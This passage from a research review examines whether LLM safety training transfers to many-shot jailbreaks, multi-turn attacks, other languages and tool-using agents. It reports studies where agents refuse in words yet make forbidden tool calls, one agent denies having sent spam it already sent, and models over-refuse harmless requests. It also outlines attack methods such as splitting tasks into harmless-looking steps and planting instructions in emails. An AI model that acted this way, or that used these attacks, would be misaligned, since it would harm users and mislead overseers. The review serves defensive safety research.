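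Arora and colleagues fitted this account to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but examples could still bring the behaviour back. This independently supports Anthropic's result but doesn't prove that the model is Bayesian, because other curves fitted the data about as well. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also suppressed the unwanted behaviour. So it may be possible to change the slope, though less easily than the level.

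*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that as the number of harmful examples grows, the model's internal representation of the final question drifts away from the region associated with refusal. The proposed defence appends one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt and requires no training.

### Fine-tuning that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a much better result from fine-tuning in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 invented exchanges in which the assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user. The target reply broke the pattern by refusing the harmful question or answering without an insult. They also included ordinary conversations of varying length and a few number-sequence tasks, which were meant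 to preserve in-context learning.

Half the attacks used the model's standard markers for who is speaking. The other half used made-up markers inside the user's message, as an attacker would have to do if the service removed the standard ones.

The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated appropriate. The longest attacks had 48 examples, except in the third set of harmful questions, where they had 28. The training examples came only from the first set of harmful questions and the insults, and the test used held-out examples from both.

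| Test set | No examples, original | No examples, fine-tuned | 4 examples, original | 4 examples, fine-tuned | Longest attack, original | Longest attack, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 99% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 99% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | – | – | 58% | 98% | 4% | 100% |

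The fine-tuned model resisted the longest attacks almost as well as plain questions, including those from two sources outside the training data. The slope also became much flatter. For insults it rose from −0.013 to about zero, and for the second set of harmful questions it became positive, so more examples made a harmful answer slightly less likely.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change the slope within the lengths used in training, but much weaker evidence about longer prompts. The attacks in training were as long as the longest ones in the test, whereas Anthropic's researchers trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested with up to 30. That difference alone might explain much of the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery instead credit the made-up markers, and report that without them the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set.

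On the first set of harmful questions, the slope was still negative after fine-tuning (−0.011). The researchers estimate that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. Many models accept much longer prompts, so for these questions the training may only have delayed the attack. The researchers suggest that training on longer attacks might delay it further.

The side effects were surprisingly small. On 200 hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it refused toxic prompts at least as often. It also did as well as the original on a parity task, in which the model must infer from up to 64 examples that it should label each digit of a sequence as even or odd. The parity result is slightly less reassuring because the training data included other number-sequence tasks. The main drawback appeared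 in long, friendly conversations, where judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. They rarely considered either model's replies inappropriate, so the difference is probably one of style.

Long prompts can also weaken safety without invented exchanges. *LongSafety* (2025) paired harmful instructions with related documents of different lengths. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew longer. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' refusal rates could rise or fall as the context grew. Training on many-shot attacks may do little here, because these prompts contain no pattern of bad behaviour for the model to resist.

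### Single-turn training and multi-turn attacks

In a multi-turn attack, the user starts with harmless questions and works towards a harmful one, often building on the model's earlier replies. Each message can look much less harmful than the conversation as a whole.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) drew attention to this gap by having expert testers hold conversations with models protected by four defences. The testers succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks. The researchers released 537 of the successful conversations as a dataset, which later studies use. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of multiple turns from that of human skill, since skilled people might also have beaten the automated attacks with a single message.

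Each turn also gives the attacker another chance to succeed, much as repeated attempts at a single question do. Attack success rates for conversations are therefore hard to compare with those for single questions, so it is more useful to compare models on the same conversations.

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison, training several chat models on 400 single-turn harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a rejected one, and testing them on seven multi-turn attacks. Two attacks replay fixed messages, and the other five adapt to the model's replies. The table shows success rates averaged over the seven attacks. Some of these averages were calculated from the individual results. An attack counts as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful.

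| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 58.7% | 59.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 60.3% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 27.3% |

SFT and DPO hardly helped. On a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, all seven comparison methods made multi-turn attacks more successful, raising their average success rate from 47.1% to between 54.7% and 59.4%. The training set was small and these models already had safety training, so thousands of single-turn refusals might help more. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that a few hundred ordinary refusals don't protect a model against multi-turn attacks.

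TRACE uses the same 400 requests but gives the tokens of each refusal different weights. It compares the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a copy $\pi_{\text{abl}}$ whose refusal direction has been removed. For token $y_j$ of the refusal, it computes

$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

The score $r_j$ is high if the token depends strongly on the refusal direction. $G_j$ is $r_j$ plus a discounted share of the later scores, and tokens with a high $G_j$ get more weight in the loss. Suppose "I" scores 1.2, "cannot" scores 2 and the remaining tokens score zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $G$ is 2.2 for "I" and 2 for "cannot", so "I" gets more weight for leading into the refusal.

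The method also lowers the probability of the rejected answer's words, and of likely alternatives to them, at a few selected positions. Like DeRTa, it trains against the harmful answer itself, which is meant to make the protection depend less on how the user elicited it.

Both parts helped. On Llama, removing the token weights raised the average attack success rate from 27.1% to 50.4%, and removing the suppression of harmful answers raised it to 34.9%. Adding the weights to ordinary DPO lowered the average rate from 58.9% to 41.3%. Li and colleagues explored settings on Llama, but the gains were about as large on the other two models in the table, so tuning to one model can't explain them.

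After TRACE training, Llama also refused more harmless XSTest prompts (17.2%, up from 5.5%). With a gentler setting, it refused 12.2% of them, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. With W-DOOR, a competing method, it refused almost as many harmless prompts (11.8%), but 59.3% of the attacks succeeded, so a general tendency to refuse explains little of TRACE's advantage. The adaptive attack introduced in *X-Teaming* (2025) still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen 3.5 9B trained with TRACE.

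### Training on whole conversations

The more direct approach is to train on conversations. *X-Boundary* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Chat with a method that alters its internal representations of harmful content. Adding multi-turn data cut the success rate of ActorAttack, one of the seven attacks above, from 63.0% to 15.5%. When Li and colleagues used the X-Boundary method on Llama with only their single-turn data, ActorAttack's success rate fell only from 58.2% to 57.3%. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that the multi-turn data caused much of the gain.

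The multi-turn data also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding more harmless examples that resemble harmful ones reduced these refusals but made multi-turn attacks succeed much more often. An extra loss term that separates harmful from harmless representations improved the trade-off.

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both single-turn and multi-turn training on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as well as text. The table shows the share of multi-turn test dialogues that passed for safety and for helpfulness.

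| Training | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Single-turn SFT | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| Single-turn SFT and reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| Multi-turn SFT | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Multi-turn SFT and reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 70.2% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, a second model writes each new user message in response to the trained model's last reply. The reward combines the average score over the conversation with the score of the worst turn, so a single unsafe reply lowers the reward more than it would in a plain average. Multi-turn training did much better than single-turn training at both stages. Helpfulness also rose, so the improvement probably didn't come from blanket refusal.

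The paper also claims that models trained on single questions perform far worse in multi-turn conversations. One such model passed 73.5% of single-turn safety tests but only 23.8% of multi-turn ones. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the training, because the two tests use different passing scores and the original model also fell from 48.3% to 12.6%.

The gains from multi-turn training carried over to single questions. The model passed 79.9% of single-turn safety tests after multi-turn SFT and 81.8% after reinforcement learning, compared with 73.5% for the best method trained on single questions. Some of this improvement may not be transfer, because the training dialogues had one to ten turns and so included some single questions. The datasets also differ in more than the number of turns, since a strong model wrote the replies in the multi-turn set. The cleanest comparison would be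 with Hu and colleagues' own single-turn training runs, but they don't report single-turn results for those.

In text-only models, training on multi-turn conversations transfers much less to single questions. *X-Teaming* also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 14,000 multi-turn conversations. Attacks on single questions in the WildGuard benchmark succeeded 25.8% of the time against the baseline model, 23.7% after this training, and 27.3% after training on SafeMTData, an older multi-turn dataset. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on average after training on the newer dataset, compared with 29.0% after training on SafeMTData.

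Some of the benefit transfers between single questions and conversations in both directions, but how much depends heavily on the method and the data. Ordinary SFT and DPO on a few hundred single questions barely helped in conversations, while TRACE produced a large gain with the same requests. Multi-turn training can help with single questions, but it isn't a reliable replacement for single-turn refusal data.

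### Other languages

Training in English can change a model's behaviour in other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used DPO on English text to make several multilingual models less toxic, and their output in other languages also became less toxic.

The paper attributes the transfer from English to other languages to neurons that contribute to toxic text in more than one language. English training that makes these neurons less active can reduce toxicity in the other languages too. The researchers could also predict how well the training would transfer to a language, because it transferred better when the model's internal representations more accurately matched English sentences with their translations in that language.

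Reducing toxicity is a different goal from resisting jailbreaks. A toxicity score measures features such as insults and threats, so polite instructions for a crime could score very low. A model might stop producing abusive text in another language and still answer harmful questions in that language. The experiment supports the idea that safety training can act on representations shared between languages, but it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

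The study also covers only languages with large or moderate amounts of text, because the scoring tool didn't support the rest. If transfer depends on shared representations, it will probably be weaker in low-resource languages, where models have seen much less text. The detailed neuron analysis mainly used one small model (1.3 billion parameters), and the study tested only DPO. Researchers need to test directly whether English refusal data protects a current model against harmful requests in a low-resource language, and include harmless requests in the same language to check for over-refusal.

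### Which change costs the most protection

Spreading a harmful request over several turns probably gets past a model's safeguards more often than adding a few dozen harmful examples to a prompt. Both the many-shot and the multi-turn experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 59.9% of the time on average against the original model. With 28 or 48 harmful examples in the prompt, the same model gave inappropriate replies to 21% to 44% of harmful questions.

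This ranking is tentative because the studies used different questions and judges, and the multi-turn attacks had several chances to succeed. The many-shot attack could also be much stronger with hundreds of examples. The language results can't be ranked because they measure toxicity. A fair comparison would test one model on the same harmful requests, asked as single questions, after many examples, over several turns and in translation, with the same number of attempts for each.

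## Chat refusals compared with tool calls

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. Ordinary refusal data teaches a model to write sentences. To call a tool, the model reads the tool descriptions that the developer puts in the prompt and produces a function name with arguments, such as a patient number and a flag to request confidential data.

The prompt therefore looks unlike the refusal data, and so does the harmful reply. Qi and colleagues found that a few opening words largely determine whether a chat reply is a refusal. Training that makes "Sure" unlikely after a harmful request may have much less effect on the tokens that open a tool call. Developers also train models to call tools when users ask for something the tools can do, which makes refusal less likely. Refusal training on chat could still carry over to tool calls, because the model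 writes both with the same weights.

### Browser agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether chat refusals carry over to tool calls. It gave 100 harmful tasks to browser agents, which are language models that control a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), GPT-4o complied with 12% of the direct requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. After people reworded the tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of them and an agent built on o1-preview attempted 63. The fair comparison between chatbot and agent is 12% against 74%, because the rewording also affected the 98.

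*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) measures how often web agents complete harmful tasks. It contains 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a similar harmless one, on four test websites: a forum, a shop, a code-hosting platform and a shop's management system. In one pair, the agent uses the shop's contact form to send either a blackmail threat or a thank-you note.

Completion rates alone are a poor measure of safety here because the agents weren't very capable. GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks but only 34.4% of the harmless ones. (The paper's abstract gives 34.7% for the harmful tasks, apparently from a judge model's count instead of the automatic check.) Human raters found that Qwen2-VL completed 22.2% of the harmful hand-written tasks and tried but failed at another 77.1%.

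Tur and colleagues therefore also checked whether each agent completed the harmful counterparts of the harmless tasks it had completed. The last column below is calculated from their safety score.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful twins completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.4% | 66.0% |
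| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 78.5% |

This adjustment probably doesn't fully remove the effect of capability. Llama refused about a third as often as GPT-4o but completed slightly fewer of the harmful twins, so it must have failed some of them for other reasons.

Human raters found that Claude refused 18.8% of the harmful tasks immediately and 45.1% after starting work, whereas chat refusals nearly always come in the first few tokens. When a person split 49 of the refused tasks into harmless-looking steps, Claude completed all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts each.

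SafeArena is weaker evidence than the browser study of a gap in refusals between chat and tool use, because it didn't test the models on the same tasks in chat. Some of its tasks, such as finding the price range of psychedelics in the shop, are mild enough that a chatbot might also comply. Both studies tested models from 2024.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) directly compared chat refusals with tool calls in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared as plain chat, as an ordinary prompt with tools, and as a prompt with tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful prompts per model.

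Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call counted as unsafe, for instance because it requested confidential data or left out a required approval. These rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools, so false alarms can't explain much of the result. The models wrote the calls, but no software ran them.

The main measure is how often a model that refused a request in chat made an unsafe call on the version of that request with tools. The fourth column below, calculated from the paper's other figures, gives the same rate for requests the model had not refused in chat.

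| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat | Unsafe call under pressure, if refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% | 9.8% |

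The gap reached 66% only for Qwen under pressure. Pressure made little difference to the other models, so most of the gap was already there with ordinary prompts.

Gupta and colleagues correctly conclude that chat refusals don't reliably transfer to tool calls. But the calculated column shows that every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat, and Llama made less than half as many. Some of this difference may come from the refused requests being more obviously harmful.

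The models also differed in how readily they used tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its score is therefore low partly because it seldom uses tools, which would make it a less useful agent.

Replacing a neutral system prompt with one that included safety reminders lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls on requests the model had refused in chat. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but hardly changed for Mistral.

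The biggest weakness of this comparison is that the prompts differed in wording as well as in whether tools were available. The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the prompts with tools named specific ones.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) largely separated the two in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a set of agent tasks with matching tools, and kept the text of each request fixed while changing only the system prompt, the tools and an added instruction. The table shows refusal rates for five of their eight models.

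| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling the models to act as agents made little difference, but showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even though the instructions told them to answer in words. This is good evidence that the presence of tools affects refusals separately from the wording of the request. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) also cites earlier work in which adding tools led to more policy violations under identical prompts.

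The explicit instruction to make the call caused much of the remaining drop, so the last column combines the effects of tool access and extra pressure to comply. The scoring also differed, since a judge model labelled the chat replies, while in the tool tests only a call to the relevant function counted as compliance. A harmful answer in prose would have counted as a refusal in those tests, so the true effect of visible tools could be larger.

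Rewording a request to suit tools may reduce refusals further. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compared 1,040 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair recasting the harmful request as a series of legitimate-looking operations. Refusals by gpt-oss-20b fell from 85.2% to 45.0%, about twice the drop that Rodríguez and colleagues measured for that model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals fell much less, from 80.7% to 69.9%.

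### Whether the model still recognises the harm

One possible explanation is that tools weaken the refusal signal. Gupta and colleagues measured this signal along each model's refusal direction, just before the reply began. It was weaker with tools than in chat for four of the five models, and showed no clear change in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a random unsafe run had a weaker signal than a random safe one.

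The researchers then reset the signal on each prompt with tools to its value on the matching chat prompt. If a weakened signal were the main cause, this should have stopped most of the unsafe calls. It stopped 13% of them in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It stopped 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls. In every model, most of the improvement came from making no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

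So the signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. Strengthening it beyond its chat level didn't solve the problem either. In Mistral and Llama, a setting strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests.

The reset experiment is a weaker test than it looks, because the direction didn't reliably control refusal in every model. Removing it in chat made Qwen refuse harmful requests more often (94%, up from 78%). Command R was the only model where the chosen direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves harmless replies nearly unchanged. Removing it there cut chat refusals from 68% to 33%, so Command R's 34% is probably the most meaningful of the five results. It suggests that the weakened signal explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

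Rodríguez and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, and it still separated them well when tools were present (AUC 0.76 to 0.91). But with tools, the models needed a noticeably stronger harm signal before they refused. In chat, most models refused even the requests that registered as least harmful, which they usually answered when tools were present.

A higher threshold with tools would explain why restoring the signal helped so little. Suppose a model refuses when the signal is above 2 in chat, but only above 5 with tools. If a request produces a signal of 4 in chat and 3 with tools, raising the signal with tools to 4 still won't produce a refusal.

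Rodríguez and colleagues also found that tools shifted the models' activations along the harm direction no more than along random directions. The weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore reflect a general change in the activations rather than a specific loss of the refusal signal. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the results, because the two studies used mostly different models and defined their directions somewhat differently. But it now looks more likely that these models detect the harm and fail to act on it than that tools prevent them from detecting it. Neither study shows which stage of training causes this.

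### Refusing in words while making the call

A model sometimes refuses in writing and makes a forbidden tool call in the same run. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma wrote that it couldn't do this but also called the record tool with the confidential option switched on.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted such cases in six models that were recent in February 2026. They gave each model tools for six regulated fields and asked it for forbidden data, mostly with a jailbreak. They used a neutral system prompt, one that added safety instructions, and one that encouraged tool use. The table covers the first two.

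| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal and forbidden call, neutral | Refusal and forbidden call, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |

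Even with the safety prompt, 219 runs (about 5%) combined a written refusal with a forbidden tool call. The problem was worst when the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools. In that setting, 211 of its 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call.

The paper misleadingly describes the refusal and the call as simultaneous. The researchers scored only the final message, after all the calls had finished, and to count as a refusal it also had to leave out the personal data planted in the records. A model could therefore have looked up the data, identified it as confidential and declined to pass it on. Of the 219 runs, 167 had exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but a model that switched to refusing after seeing the data would also make one call and then refuse.

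An agent's refusal can come too late if it has already used a tool to do harm. Looking up a record may already break privacy rules, and some actions are impossible to undo. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent whose final message said it couldn't help submit spam, although it had already submitted the spam. A test that checks only the final message can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

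The severity of the forbidden calls is also debatable. In four of the six fields, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, and the test tools returned all their data whatever the model asked for, though their descriptions warned that the data was sensitive. The rules also flagged 3.8% of runs on legitimate requests overall, but 14.2% of DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's results are the least certain.

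Claude's lead is also hard to interpret because it made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools and isn't better at following policy. This conclusion is too strong, because making no call is the right response to a request for forbidden data, and leaving those runs out removes many of Claude's successes. Comparing how often each model used tools on the legitimate requests would better separate caution from reluctance to use tools.

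Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that the mismatch arises because models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and safety training mainly affects the words. Any separation seems far from complete, however, because their safety prompt of a few sentences more than doubled GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

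In all the tests so far, the user asks for something harmful. An agent can also do harm when the user's request is innocent, because an attacker can plant instructions in the files, emails and web pages the agent reads. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

A malicious instruction in a tool result requires a different response from a harmful user request. If a user asks for a summary of the day's emails and one email contains an instruction to forward a password, the agent should write the summary and ignore the instruction. Refusing the whole task would be over-refusal. Ordinary refusal data teaches the model to judge the user's request, so it has no examples of completing a task while ignoring an instruction found along the way.

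*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 120 such cases. Each case had up to 64 turns of ordinary office work, during which the agent met the planted text in a skill file (a file of working instructions), an email or a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

| Model | All attacks | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
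| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |

Attacks worked best when placed in the sources an agent has most reason to trust. The software around the model may also matter. Sonnet's overall rate ranged from 40.0% to 48.6% across three agent frameworks, but with so few cases, that difference could be noise.

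These rates are weak evidence of whether refusals transfer from chat to tool calls, because the user never made a harmful request that the model could refuse. Some of the planted text wasn't an instruction at all. In a comparison of three similar web pages, Sonnet checked other sources when a page contained an instruction, but accepted false information that a page stated as fact.

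## Training experiments on agents and later tasks

Most tests of tool calls use models already trained by their developers, so they can't isolate the effect of refusal training. To isolate it, researchers have to change the training themselves and count the tool calls before and after. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this in *Before Retrieval Begins* with seven open-weight chat models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

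### Text refusals and calls to a web tool

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench's validation split and 80 harmless instructions. They used eight short refusals as target responses to the harmful requests and GPT-4o's answers as targets for the harmless ones. No training example contained a tool description or a tool call. They trained with LoRA for three passes over the data, or about 60 updates.

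In the test, each model had one tool, which fetched web pages. Each harmful request gave the address of a relevant page and asked the model to use that page for one of 296 other HarmBench behaviours. The harmless version gave the same address and asked for a summary. The table shows how often each model called the tool.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, before | Harmless requests, after |
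|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0% | 95.3% | 0% |

In the first three models, harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. This is the most direct evidence so far that text refusals can transfer to tool calls. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are both Llama 3.1 models of the same size, so the large difference between their results probably comes from their earlier fine-tuning.

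The other four results are much less encouraging. Llama-3.2-3B lost almost a fifth of its harmless calls. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool altogether, and Qwen began producing repeated tool-call tokens whatever the request. Nawal and colleagues treat the last three as failures of the recipe and exclude them from their comparison. That is reasonable for testing whether transfer can happen at all, but a developer who applied this recipe to all seven models would have got a usable agent from only three.

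The researchers trained every model with the same recipe and a single random seed, and they describe the experiment as a pilot. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the failures, and one of the successes might have failed with a second seed.

The experiment also lacks a run that trains on harmless text alone. The Granite and Mistral-7B results show that a short round of training without tool calls can eliminate tool use. Milder damage of this kind could have reduced harmful calls in the other models, and it might barely show on summary requests, which nearly always led to a call before training. It probably doesn't explain the whole reduction in Hermes and Mistral-Nemo, where the percentage-point drop in harmful calls was more than ten times the drop in harmless ones.

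Asking for a summary is also an easy test of over-refusal. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers tried requests on the same harmful topics but with a protective or educational purpose, such as fact-checking, and six of the seven models called the tool at least 99.7% of the time. They don't report this test for the fine-tuned models, so it's unclear whether the training taught those models to avoid the topics as well as the harmful requests.

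The untrained models, at least, seemed to respond more to what the user wanted done than to the topic. In 147 requests, the researchers separately neutralised the topic, the requested operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and the phrase asking for detail. Neutralising the operation raised the calling rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. This is roughly the desired behaviour, because replacing "explain how to produce" with "describe" often makes a request harmless. It is weaker evidence that the models recognised harm, because neutralising the operation also changed the wording, and Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern.

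In one of the three successful models, prompting worked nearly as well as training. Adding a safety warning and a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls lowered harmful calls by 16.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 35.8 points in Hermes, but raised them slightly in Qwen. The starting rates in these runs differed a little from those in the table, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

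#### Why transfer varied between models

The variation may arise because some models use the same internal signal to refuse in words and to withhold a tool call. Nawal and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from chats without the tool, then shifted the models' activations along it at the point where the model decides whether to call. Compared with an equal shift in a random direction, this lowered harmful calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the three models in which the training transferred cleanly, and the strength of that transfer followed the same order.

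The match is suggestive, but with only three models it could be due to chance, and the researchers chose the strength of the shift separately for each. The shift raised the calling rate by 11.9 points in Qwen but had no clear effect in the other three models, partly because the random shifts had already pushed two of them to an extreme.

Even where the signals overlap, a model can refuse a request and still call the tool. Before fine-tuning, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The model hadn't yet seen the page, so it can't have been refusing in response to what the tool returned, as it might have been in the mixed runs in *Mind the GAP*.

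### Harm when the model makes no call

Fewer harmful calls don't guarantee fewer harmful answers, because the model can answer from what it already knows. Nawal and colleagues therefore count harm in both cases:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call})$$

The first term covers harmful answers after the model has fetched the page. The second covers harmful answers without it. Mistral-7B shows why the second term matters. Before fine-tuning, it called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, all of which ended in a harmful answer. It also gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the requests on which it made no call. The total is

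$$0.078 \times 1 + 0.922 \times 0.645 \approx 0.67$$

A test that counted only harm after a call would rank Mistral-7B as the safest of the seven models, although its total harm was the third highest. The second term added an average of 11.2 percentage points across the seven models. About three quarters of that came from Mistral-7B, and none came from the two Llama models.

The researchers report total harm only for the models before fine-tuning, but a rough estimate of the training's effect is possible. If Hermes still gave harmful answers after a call as often as before fine-tuning (76.8% of the time), the first term would fall from 64.9% to about 23%. Under the same assumption, it would fall from 42.2% to about 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. The true figures could well be lower, since the training teaches models to refuse in words, but that depends on how they now answer when they don't call the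 tool.

The harm rates depend on the score at which a reply counts as harmful. The main results count replies that the judge scores at least 3 out of 5, which includes related content that isn't plainly inappropriate. Requiring at least a 4 lowers the average rate of harm after a call from 74.5% to 59.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 60.1% to 24.0%.

Because this tool only reads pages, the formula includes no penalty for calling it. The researchers didn't test tools that send messages or make payments, where the call itself can cause harm.

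### Training on agent tasks

If refusals learned from chat data don't transfer reliably to agents, an obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse harmful tasks in which it has tools. The training data then also needs harmless tasks that the agent completes.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FalseReject, built such a dataset in *AgentAlign*. They began with 240 "behaviour chains", sequences of one to five abstract actions, such as searching the web and then managing files. For each action they wrote several simulated tools. A chain of three actions with three tools each, for example, gives 27 combinations. A language model then turned samples of these combinations into specific requests.

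The same chains produced both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless ones included borderline cases, such as legitimate security testing and medical research. This applies the near-miss idea from chat training to agents.

A language model then looked for harmful requests that could be read as innocent and harmless requests that could be read as harmful. Mistral Large, which rarely refused agent tasks, then attempted the requests, revealing any that lacked necessary details. Claude 3.5 Haiku supplied the refusals, and Mistral Large supplied full sequences of tool calls for the harmless tasks. The final dataset had 18,749 rows, including 4,010 examples from two existing tool-use datasets.

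The researchers fine-tuned three small models and tested them on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful agent tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The harmless task score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The "refusal prompt" column shows results for the original model when prompted to refuse harmful requests.

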